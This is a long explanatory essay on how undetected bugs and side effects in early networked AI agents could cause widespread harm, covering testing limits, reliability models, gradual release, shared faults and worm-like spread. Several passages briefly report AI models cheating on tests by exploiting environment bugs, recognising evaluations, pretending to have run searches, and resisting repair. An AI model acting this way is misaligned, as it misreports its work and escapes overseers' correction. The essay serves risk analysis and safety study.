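# Bugs and unintended side effects in early versions of advanced AI systems connected to computer networks

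## The argument and its premises

The first versions of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system will contain mistakes that nobody has found yet. If those versions can reach many other computers, one mistake may do a lot of harm before anyone stops it. This argument concerns ordinary software faults, whereas most public discussion of danger from AI concerns machines that turn on people, or people who use machines to attack one another.

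An imaginary company that sells server maintenance has just trained an AI model to clean up its customers' machines over the internet by deleting old files that no program uses. For each file, the model queries the server for the number of programs that depend on it. A few lines of code pass the answer back, but they mistakenly return zero when a server takes too long to reply. In the company's tests every server replied at once, so nobody saw this happen. On the real internet, one server in ten is slow. The model works through 200 servers a minute, and twenty minutes pass before a customer complains and an engineer stops the model. By then it has visited 4,000 servers and deleted files that were in use on about 400 of them. Perhaps a hundred of those servers had no backup. A technician working by hand with the same faulty code, at five minutes a server, would have reached only four servers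 in that time.

The mistake in the code is a *bug*, an error in code, configuration or training set-up that makes a system do something its makers did not intend. If the model's constant queries also slowed down a directory service that thousands of unrelated businesses share, that would be a *side effect*. A side effect is a change to the world that a system causes while pursuing its task, and that is neither part of the task nor ruled out by it. It can happen without any error in the code.

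The model is an *agent*, meaning that it takes actions with software tools over many steps instead of only answering. It is also an *early version*, a system with little record of use. The term covers checkpoints saved partway through training, internal research models, pre-release models and first public releases. The company tested the model in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it, and then gave it *network access*, the ability to send data or commands to other computers. Network access can range from one internal server to the open internet. The model did what its developers wanted, but acted on false information, so the case does not involve *misalignment*, a model's disposition to act against what its developers intend.

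### Four premises, two conclusions

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Early versions of AI systems contain faults that nobody has discovered.
2. Testing before use cannot rule out the faults that matter.
3. Network access lets one fault act on many systems before people can react.
4. Some of the effects are hard to undo.

If all four hold, large harm requires neither malice nor superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one.

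The premises do not specify how large the harm would be, and the same words are often used for two different conclusions. The *modest conclusion* is that a fault in an early version could cause costly, widespread damage, such as lost data, interrupted services and conceivably some deaths. The *strong conclusion* is that it could cause a global catastrophe. The maintenance agent illustrates the modest conclusion but is not evidence for the strong one, which requires a further claim about what the system is connected to and why people could not recover. The premises also do not specify how often such accidents would happen, and could all be true of a kind that happens once a century.

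### Where the premises come from

The point about speed is the oldest. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines can escape effective human supervision without surpassing human intelligence, because they act faster than people do. An off switch is not enough, because the operator must also learn in time that there is a reason to use it, and with a fast machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory works as designed, and the problem develops over months, which is slow for a computer. The risk depends on how fast the machine acts compared with how fast someone who can intervene learns of the problem.

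For the idea that AI systems go wrong by accident, the usual reference is the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, reproduced the relevant passage in MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). Russell and Norvig ask whether an AI system is riskier than traditional software, and they look at three sources of risk:

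- The system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack.
- Its designers may specify the wrong objective. A system told to minimise human suffering could satisfy the instruction by ending the human race.
- Its learning may carry it towards behaviour that nobody intended. Russell and Norvig consider this the most serious of the three and the only one unique to AI.

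Secondhand versions of this list sometimes start with hidden bugs, but the textbook passage starts with misperception. A bug can cause misperception, as when the maintenance agent misjudged which files were in use, but misperception can also arise in bug-free code. The textbook therefore supports the first premise more loosely than its reputation suggests.

In *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research put programming errors first among five classes of risk. The others were cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", the handover of control between people and machines, and economic disruption. The Sorcerer's Apprentice risk is named after the fable of a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop, which Wiener had also used. In their version,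 a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car does 125 miles an hour. That is a side effect in the sense above, because the passenger asked for speed and ruled nothing out.

They also made the point about access. They imagined an autonomous system that controlled weapons, large parts of the financial markets, or devices that synthesise biological molecules, without careful human oversight. They wrote that such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks."

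Gary Marcus (2014) had made much the same case ten months earlier in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, an essay published in *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2014. Marcus was a professor at New York University who also ran an AI start-up. A column in the trade magazine Electronic Design, *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014), discussed his essay on the 13th. Marcus thought that any threat to the species was still many decades off. In a passage that the website OODA Loop reposted the following April, he raised a nearer worry that even a machine well short of superintelligence can cause great harm once people give it enough power. He was thinking of stock market flash crashes, in which minor bugs had lost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes.

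The early literature on testing is less one-sided than the second premise. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that engineers validate autopilot and spacecraft software to a very high standard, and they wanted the same for AI. But they named two problems that this practice had not solved for AI: how to guarantee that a system built by machine learning behaves properly, and how to ensure good behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. The slow servers in the imaginary case are an example of the second problem.

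Turchin and Denkenberger, two researchers on catastrophic risk, are more pessimistic. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that the number of internal states of a complex AI grows combinatorially, so that testing becomes difficult and eventually intractable. (Forty on-off settings already have about a trillion combinations.) They add that bugs may come from interactions between parts that each work correctly, and that the first programmers may leave "sleeping" bugs that appear only much later. However, they are describing an AI that already runs the world. The combinatorial argument also applies to any large program, and engineers do ship large programs that work, so it can't establish by itself how many dangerous faults get through.

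Faults still matter after a system is released. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classified the ways an AI could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (deliberate action, mistakes, the environment, or the system's own self-modification). The mistakes he listed before deployment include simple bugs in the source code, badly chosen weights in the function that scores the system's performance, and goals at odds with human values. He noted that a deployed system may still contain undetected bugs, and that users can add mistakes of their own by giving badly thought-out commands. His environmental causes include a cosmic ray flipping a single bit in memory. Yampolskiy ranked deliberate malice as a greater danger than accidents, because someone who builds a harmful system on purpose can include every other kind of fault in it.

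Turchin and Denkenberger's grid gives "AI's errors and bugs" a separate column, next to "Human error" and "Non-aligned AI". They also call the risks of early AI underexplored, but this supports the argument less directly than it might seem. Their example of a neglected early risk is a computer virus with some AI built in, which somebody would have to write deliberately. The "young AI" they discuss at length is slightly above human level, already improving itself and fighting for its own survival, so it is very different from a new product with a flaw. The entry closest to the present argument is "Early adoption of untested AI solutions", which they classify as a risk that people take knowingly for gain.

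None of these writers defends the fourth premise at any length. They mostly assume that some damage is permanent. That is obviously true of deaths but much less obvious for most damage done on computers, where a decent backup can limit the harm to a few hours of disruption.

### What the strong conclusion needs

*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine that carried Dietterich and Horvitz's list, later published a viewpoint that sharply separates the two conclusions. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* argues that the listed dangers come from AI that is too dumb for its job, and that dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity. It makes one exception, for a dumb machine with the authority to fire weapons of mass destruction. Its example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of 1983 to detect Soviet missile launches from space and destroy the missiles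 with lasers within seconds, too fast for any person to check the alarm. Many computer scientists, including the viewpoint's author, argued that the system would most likely start a war over a false alarm. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and human operators had stepped in. Such a fault is no bigger than the one in the maintenance agent, but it could be catastrophic because of what the system controls.

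Without weapons, the most plausible route to catastrophe is the collapse of infrastructure. Turchin and Denkenberger, who count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, describe how failures in power, transport and food production could lead to famine. Yet they judge that even a hostile AI virus would not cause extinction if it hit only one kind of target. It would have to reach nearly all computerised systems or arrive together with many other viruses. They also assume a designer who wanted maximum damage, which an accident would lack. In *A Map*, an earlier chart of AI failures, Turchin says it is unlikely, though conceivable, that an AI that has not begun to improve itself would cause extinction.

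Large accidents may also limit themselves. The forum post *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that AI systems of only moderate ability could defeat humanity because institutions respond so badly to new threats. One commenter replied that many disasters would leave survivors but shut down chip factories or research labs that AI development depends on, which would stop the AI too. This objection seems good where the harm runs through computers, since a faulty agent depends on the same networks and power stations that it is damaging. It does not apply to a missile or a pathogen, which would keep doing harm after the computers were off.

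### How this differs from an AI that seeks power

In the better-known argument about catastrophe, a system has goals of its own, and resources and continued operation are useful to it whatever those goals are. The system therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, and it succeeds if it is capable enough. The argument from bugs does not depend on any of these premises. The maintenance agent stopped when the engineer pulled the plug, but for twenty minutes the company had lacked the necessary knowledge.

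This difference affects which precautions are worth having. A limit of ten servers an hour, or a backup before each deletion, would have made the imaginary accident trivial, but a capable opponent would look for a way around both. Greater intelligence increases the danger in the argument about power, but it may reduce the danger from bugs. A sharper agent might have found it odd that a tenth of its servers held nothing but unused files, although people also give more access to an agent they think is sharp. Google DeepMind lists "mistakes" separately from misalignment among its risks, and the separation works well in cases like this one.

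This argument works much less well when the bug is in the training. Developers don't write a modern model's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model tries tasks, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored higher, so an error in that program affects what the model learns. Yampolskiy gave the example of a hacker flipping a sign, plus for minus, so that a system for curing cancer tries to maximise the number of cases. The forum post on low-competence failures recounts that a sign error got into a training run at OpenAI during routine changes to the code, and the model learned to produce the text that human raters had been told to mark down.

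When a coding error causes a model to be trained on the wrong score, the cause is a bug, but the result is misalignment, a model with a disposition its developers never wanted. One practical test is whether correcting the code fixes the behavior. The maintenance agent would behave properly as soon as its code was corrected, but a model trained on the wrong score would not, because the error is now in the model itself and the developers have to retrain it or go back to an earlier copy. Yampolskiy put simple bugs and misaligned goals in the same cell of his grid. He also included a design mistake that erases the difference between them, which is failing to make a system cooperate with the people who maintain it. He argued that a system with that flaw will try to protect itself from repair. Turchin and Denkenberger separated the two categories, but they also counted errors in programming an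 AI's goals as human error until the AI becomes an agent in its own right, and they gave no test for when that happens. How to classify an accident is no longer a hypothetical question, because in some of the 2026 incidents at AI companies, flawed test tasks and models disposed to cheat contributed to the same event.

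## Why testing cannot clear a first version

Testing is the developers' main chance to find a mistake, whether in the code or in the model, before it does harm. The argument's second premise is that testing before use cannot rule out the faults that matter. The case for this premise is mostly arithmetic, which engineers worked out decades before modern AI.

### What a clean record proves

A new agent that completes n test runs without a failure may still have a true failure rate, p, above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995)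 recommended this rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in some procedure.

After a thousand clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a million customer runs a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the company would need three million clean runs.

The 3,000 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since a perfect agent would also produce a thousand clean runs. The rule also counts all failures equally, whether the agent misnames a file or wipes a server.

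The 3/n bound requires tests that resemble real use. In the maintenance agent's case, one real server in ten was slow, so a test on just thirty servers picked at random would have had a 96% chance of including a slow one. The company's own servers all replied immediately, so even a million clean runs on them would not have shown how the agent handled slow ones. Engineers call the mix of inputs that a program meets in practice, with the frequency of each, its *operational profile*, and the bound applies only to the profile that the tests followed. The bound also requires the runs to be independent. A thousand runs that are variations on fifty situations count as something closer to fifty independent runs, which puts the bound near 6%.

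### Finding faults and fixing them

Developers don't stop at the first failure, of course. They fix the fault and test again, and the program improves. Goel and Okumoto proposed one of the standard models of this *reliability growth* in 1979:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the number of failures to expect by time t, a is the number of faults at the start, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault shows itself. The number of failures per day is the slope of the curve, ab·e^(−bt). A program with 100 faults and b = 0.05 a day would develop like this:

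| Day | Failures per day | Faults left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 22 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 90 | 0.06 | 1 |

The model behind these figures, in which faults halve every two weeks, assumes that faults are independent, that each is equally likely to appear, and that developers repair each one at once without creating another. If all this were true, a patient company could simply wait. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006), in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*, point out that assuming instant, perfect repair makes such estimates optimistic. A chapter on defence software from the US National Academies says growth models are of "at best, limited use" for prediction, mainly because repairs sometimes introduce new defects. The table also measures time in days, which makes sense only if the program runs about the same amount every day. When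 Tandem Computers (1996) tried such models on its own products, it got credible results with processor time but not with calendar time.

Some faults are much harder to find than others, and assuming otherwise is the most damaging mistake. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems that E. N. Adams published in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1984. They report that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They explain that faults causing frequent failures turn up first, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer and longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In their own example, a military command and control system, about twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures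 less than four times as long.

Adams concluded from his data that most of the benefit came from fixing a few frequent faults early, and that for a typical user, preventive repair of the rest was hardly worth the trouble. That advice is sensible for one machine, but if a million copies ran at once, a fault that one machine would hit once in 5,000 years would appear about every two days.

### Rates too low to test for

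Some systems need failure rates so low that testing cannot confirm them in any practical amount of time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight control system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would take 114 years. Reliability growth models, which project how the failure rate falls as bugs are removed, don't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program from an earlier experiment and extended the trend. Under the model, 23 bugs would have to be removed, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

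Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running as long again before it fails. After a thousand hours without failure, the odds of another thousand are even. Anyone who wants even odds on a billion hours must either watch the program run that long without failing or have very strong grounds for confidence before the test begins.

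Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it meets the aircraft standard. An AI agent that queries thousands of servers an hour falls far outside this exception. However, an AI company can test thousands of copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow aircraft engineers more than ten. The company can complete three million runs if the tasks are short and a program can check the results.

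Whether testing is enough depends on the failure rate people will accept. If a failure wastes one customer's afternoon, a decent test programme can show that failures are rare enough. If a failure could be a global catastrophe, the acceptable rate is presumably far below the one for aircraft, and far too low for tests of the whole system to demonstrate. Confidence would have to come from something else, such as limits on what the system can reach. The difficulty of ruling out a catastrophic fault does not make one more likely to exist, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could cause catastrophe, makes this point about evaluation gaps in general, which create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden danger exists. But even if no fault is catastrophic, one that strikes once in 100,000 runs would probably survive a thousand tests, and at a million runs a day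 it would strike about ten times daily.

### What changes when the system learns

Butler and Finelli could assume that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, the statement of what it should do with each input. Nobody can write a complete specification for "tidy up this customer's servers", and without one, testers can't always recognise a failure. A mathematical proof of correctness might otherwise cover cases that no test reaches, but here there is no definite specification to prove the software against. Littlewood and Strigini had a related worry that even ordinary software can be faulty despite a flawless proof, because the proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings.

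METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had difficulty judging whether a model has succeeded. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its test suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored these and found none useful. A computer can run and check a coding task overnight, but a task like this takes up a researcher's time on every trial.

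Longer tasks also reduce the number of tests a company can run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in its original measurement took people eight hours or less, which is too short for models that keep improving. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists each work through fifty 32-hour tasks, to establish how long a person needs, would take 3,200 hours and probably cost over a million dollars. A company looking only for bugs wouldn't need the human times, but someone would still have to check fifty long pieces of work. If none of the fifty contained a bug, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 6%.

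Tests are software too, and have their own bugs. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating, which METR defines to include exploiting bugs in the test environment. They detected more cheating than in any public model they had tested with the same set-up. Such a model may pass by doing the task or by exploiting a bug in the test, and the 3/n rule is valid only if the tester can tell which it did.

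#### Tests and real use

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict from that how reliable it would be in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts wrote and published in February 2026, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that an AI system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The report also finds that tests often overstate a system's usefulness. Its evidence stops at December 2025, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, still lists the step from laboratory tests to real settings as an unsolved difficulty. Also in 2026, Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem behind some unintended actions by its models.

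Tests of an agent with network access tend to leave out the network. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the dilemma. Rebuilding every outside system that an agent might touch is often infeasible, but running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test was meant to forecast.

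One compromise already tried is to have a second model simulate the outside world. It generates a plausible reply to each of the agent's commands, using records of earlier sessions, a copy of the code and read-only access to network services. When the second model had all of these, another model shown a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The records are useful partly because they include occasional failed connections. A simulation based on them might have caught the maintenance agent's bug, but only if an earlier version had already encountered a slow server.

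#### Models that notice the test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easy it is to tell a test from real use by asking GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from evaluations. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Tests were often recognizable from their format, such as exam-style questions. Recognizing a test when asked does not necessarily mean behaving differently in it. When the model was not asked, it reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1% to 27% of runs on misalignment tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

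If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its clean runs are evidence only about its behaviour under test. In the worst case, it recognises every test, and none of its clean runs are evidence about real use. This is a serious problem when testers are looking for misalignment, or for training bugs that have given a model bad dispositions. It matters much less for ordinary faults, because the line of code that returned zero for a slow server would have done so whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

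#### A new version

Every repair changes the program that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so the only way to be sure it is at least as reliable as before is to run it for a long time again. They add that some large systems, after many repairs, reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

A company's record of good releases gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone with no prior opinion, the expected chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good releases therefore leave a one in seven chance that the sixth is bad, even assuming it is the same kind of product as the other five. They knew of no measure of similarity between programs that could show whether that assumption holds. Retraining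 an AI model can also introduce behaviour that the previous version never showed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The company calls this "calculator hacking", and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied.

### The case for learning from use

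Someone can accept all of these numbers and still think the danger is overstated, because the numbers describe what developers can establish before release, and developers learn a great deal afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini point out that very reliable complex software exists. The telephone switches of the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for this reliability came from many copies in daily use, and no laboratory test could have supplied it.

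On this view, a company should first give a new system to a few users, in uses where mistakes do little harm, and add more users as its record grows. Frequent faults tend to show up first, which is a problem for testers but helps in a gradual release. If the maintenance company had started with ten customers' servers, it would have had a 65% chance of hitting the bug there, and one or two customers would have lost files if it did. Real use has the right operational profile by definition, at least for the users included. It also provides more runs than most test programmes do. A million runs in one day without a failure would bring the 3/n bound down to three in a million.

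A new version also usually resembles the old one, so what people learned about the old one should still be of some use. Engineers in other fields rely on this when they change a trusted design one part at a time.

Williams and colleagues offer the best evidence that the same holds for AI models. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, they took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how many of those replies contained misbehaviour. After the release, they compared the forecast with what had happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five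 of the real ones.

An even simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, did about as well. The elaborate method beat it on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This supports the view that a new version tends to behave like the previous one, and suggests that the claim that each version starts from zero is too strong. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by half or more, so the earlier model's record was only a rough guide, though still far better than none.

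Continuity between versions still has limits, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the gap more to differences between their replay system and the real one than to changes in what users asked. The method will also usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The forecasts also come from chat, and they warn against treating them as evidence about models that suddenly gain new abilities to act. This last limit matters most for early versions with network access, because a clean record in chat is weak evidence of what a model will do with a connection to other people's servers, and the first model to get such a connection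 has no predecessor whose record would help.

Gradual release depends on someone noticing the failures. If the maintenance agent deletes a file that the customer needs only for the annual accounts, nobody complains for months, so the company assumes the agent is working and adds more customers. Low-stakes use must also trigger the same faults as high-stakes use, which it won't if the fault is in a command that only trusted customers can run. Some early versions also run before there are any customers. A training checkpoint or an internal research model may have access to the company's network months before the public release.

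Some faults do not exist at small scale. The maintenance agent would slow down the shared directory service only when enough copies queried it at once. There would be no slowdown with ten or even thirty servers. However carefully the company widened the release, the slowdown would appear only once the agent was already running almost everywhere.

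## How network connections enlarge the damage from one fault

The maintenance agent did lasting harm to about a hundred servers. The total damage in an accident like that depends on how many systems the faulty one can reach, how fast it acts on them, how long people take to notice, how long they then take to stop it, and how much of the harm they can undo. The number of systems affected is the agent's speed multiplied by the sum of the two delays, up to the number it can reach. If an agent is ten times as fast, people therefore have to stop it ten times as soon to keep the damage the same. Extra reach makes no difference if people stop the agent before it runs out of systems. The maintenance agent would have visited the same 4,000 servers whether it had access to 10,000 or to ten million.

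A network connection adds reach and speed, and it can enlarge the damage in three ways. One system can act directly on many others, as the maintenance agent did. Many copies of one model can share a fault and fail together. An error can also pass from system to system, for instance in a software package like the one that 15 systems installed in one of the 2026 incidents at AI companies.

When one system acts directly on many others, the damage grows at a constant rate. In another twenty minutes, another 400 servers would have lost some of their files. Damage from shared faults and spreading errors doesn't follow this pattern.

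### Copies that fail together

Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of its agent, and each copy fails on average one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and a day with ten or more failures comes about once in 25,000 years. If all the failures instead come from one shared fault, such as a calculation that goes wrong only on certain dates, no copy fails for nearly three years, and then all 1,000 fail on the same day. The average is one failure a day in both cases. One technician can repair a server a day, but no company keeps enough technicians to repair 1,000 servers in a day.

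When many systems fail at once because they share a fault, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. A shared fault also weakens backups. If an agent misses a dangerous deletion one time in a hundred, and an independent checker does too, both miss the same deletion only once in 10,000 times. If the checker is a copy of the agent, it may miss the same deletions the agent does, and the rate could stay at one in a hundred.

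In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect shared faults to be common among AI agents. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. Rival companies' models may also share flaws because their training data overlap.

Copies of a model do not always act alike, though. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents built from large language models (LLMs) generate their outputs partly at random and may act differently under identical conditions. A weakness in the model may therefore affect only some copies, whereas a bug in the ordinary code around the model, like the one that returned zero for a slow server, affects every copy that meets the condition that triggers it.

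In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how connections enlarge the damage from one fault. They built teams of agents from three open models in the Qwen family, arranged each team in six ways, including a chain, a vote and a debate, and had them answer questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Then they planted a factual error. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared material received the same error, and by about two to four points when only one agent received it.

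The largest model gave the most right answers when there was no planted error, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. In one team of agents using a smaller model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. The agents shared a false statement in what they read rather than a bug in the model, so the experiment is only an analogy for a shared bug. It does show how much a group's ability to correct itself depends on its members not all making the same mistake.

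### Errors that spread

An error that passes from system to system can be modelled like a disease. Suppose that each affected system passes the fault to three others, and that the fault takes hold in each with probability 0.3. Each affected system then produces 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new ones on average. Epidemiologists call this average the *reproduction number*, R. The first system leads to 0.9 others, those lead to 0.81, and so on, and the expected total, counting the first, is

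1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

If the probability is 0.4 instead, R is 1.2 and the sum has no limit. Each round is on average a fifth larger than the one before, and the fiftieth round alone adds about 9,100 systems. A small change in the probability makes an enormous difference when R is near 1:

| Chance that the fault takes hold | R | Expected total affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
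| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | no built-in limit |

Individual cases vary a lot around these averages. At 0.3, about a third of faults never leave the first system, while roughly one in seventy reaches a hundred systems or more. At 0.4, 56% of faults die out without intervention. Two such faults would both die out 31% of the time, and a company that saw this happen could wrongly conclude that this kind of fault doesn't spread.

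The model assumes that every contact is with a fresh system and that nobody intervenes. In a real network, the fault increasingly reaches systems that already have it or are immune, so growth flattens out. People also intervene, and R depends on how soon they do. R equals the number of new systems each affected system reaches per minute, multiplied by the number of minutes until somebody stops that system.

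### How fast spread can be

In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. They recorded 74,856 addresses of infected machines in half an hour and treat that count as a lower bound.

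If infections kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, they would spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. The Slammer worm took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines because its own traffic clogged the network.

Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 37 minutes, would have roughly tripled during an hour's delay. Each machine with Slammer infected about seven others a minute at first. For each to infect fewer than one other on average, operators would have had to disconnect it within about nine seconds, which is too little time for a person to diagnose a database server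 that is behaving strangely.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) attributes most of Slammer's disruption to the volume of its traffic, which saturated connections and crashed network equipment. The worm carried no instructions to destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and data-entry terminals failed at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Two mistakes in the worm's random number generator limited each copy to part of the internet's addresses, but this hardly mattered because so many copies were running.

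Slammer is evidence of how fast a network can carry a fault, but not of how often accidents spread, because somebody wrote it to spread. An AI agent with a bug usually can't copy the bug to other machines. The Morris worm of 1988 is a closer parallel, since its author's mistake made it copy itself far more than he intended.

### Tight coupling and "normal accidents"

The branching model treats all systems as alike and has a single fault passing between them. But many industrial accidents begin with several small failures that combine. The sociologist Charles Perrow started by studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, and in *Normal Accidents* (1984) he explained such accidents by two properties of the systems in which they happen.

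*Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see. *Tight coupling*, which Perrow defined as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items", means that trouble in one item directly affects the next. When a system has both properties, operators need more time to understand a problem but have less time to do it. Sooner or later, failures that would be harmless separately will combine into an accident before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

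Perrow also argued that adding safeguards can make a system less safe, because each safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke loose in the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had installed the zirconium as an extra safety feature.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI systems fit this description, perhaps better than nuclear plants do. He cited estimates of 15 to 50 errors in every thousand lines of ordinary industrial software. Systems that learn are also opaque, so after a failure people may be unable to tell whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or something else. They may also fail to recognise a near miss, and so lose the chance to learn from it before an accident happens. AI systems can also act too fast for a human supervisor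 to step in.

Maas argues that automatic monitors and tripwires don't fully solve this, because they add complexity and encourage operators to trust the machine. His example is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. It had misidentified the aircraft, and its crews habitually accepted its identifications.

Maas made an exception for cases where people carry out an AI system's decisions slowly. A court that uses an algorithm's advice on sentencing has time to spot a mistake, but an operator on a battlefield or in a fast market may lose by waiting. He suggested coupling systems less tightly, making them less opaque, limiting their speed and autonomy outside the intended setting, and using a variety of designs, though he called these remedies largely speculative.

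Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) went further and concluded that a normal accident with AI will eventually happen under current methods. That may be true, but it is hard to test because the theory gives no rate, so fifty years without an accident would not refute it. Neither argument establishes how large the accident would be.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They think he considered only one way to improve safety, adding redundant parts. Engineers can also simplify a design, remove a hazard, or loosen the coupling.

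Dulac and colleagues' best example is air traffic control. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, restrict how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Dulac and colleagues also point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink. This matters for the argument from bugs because engineers can limit what a fault does even if testing cannot find it.

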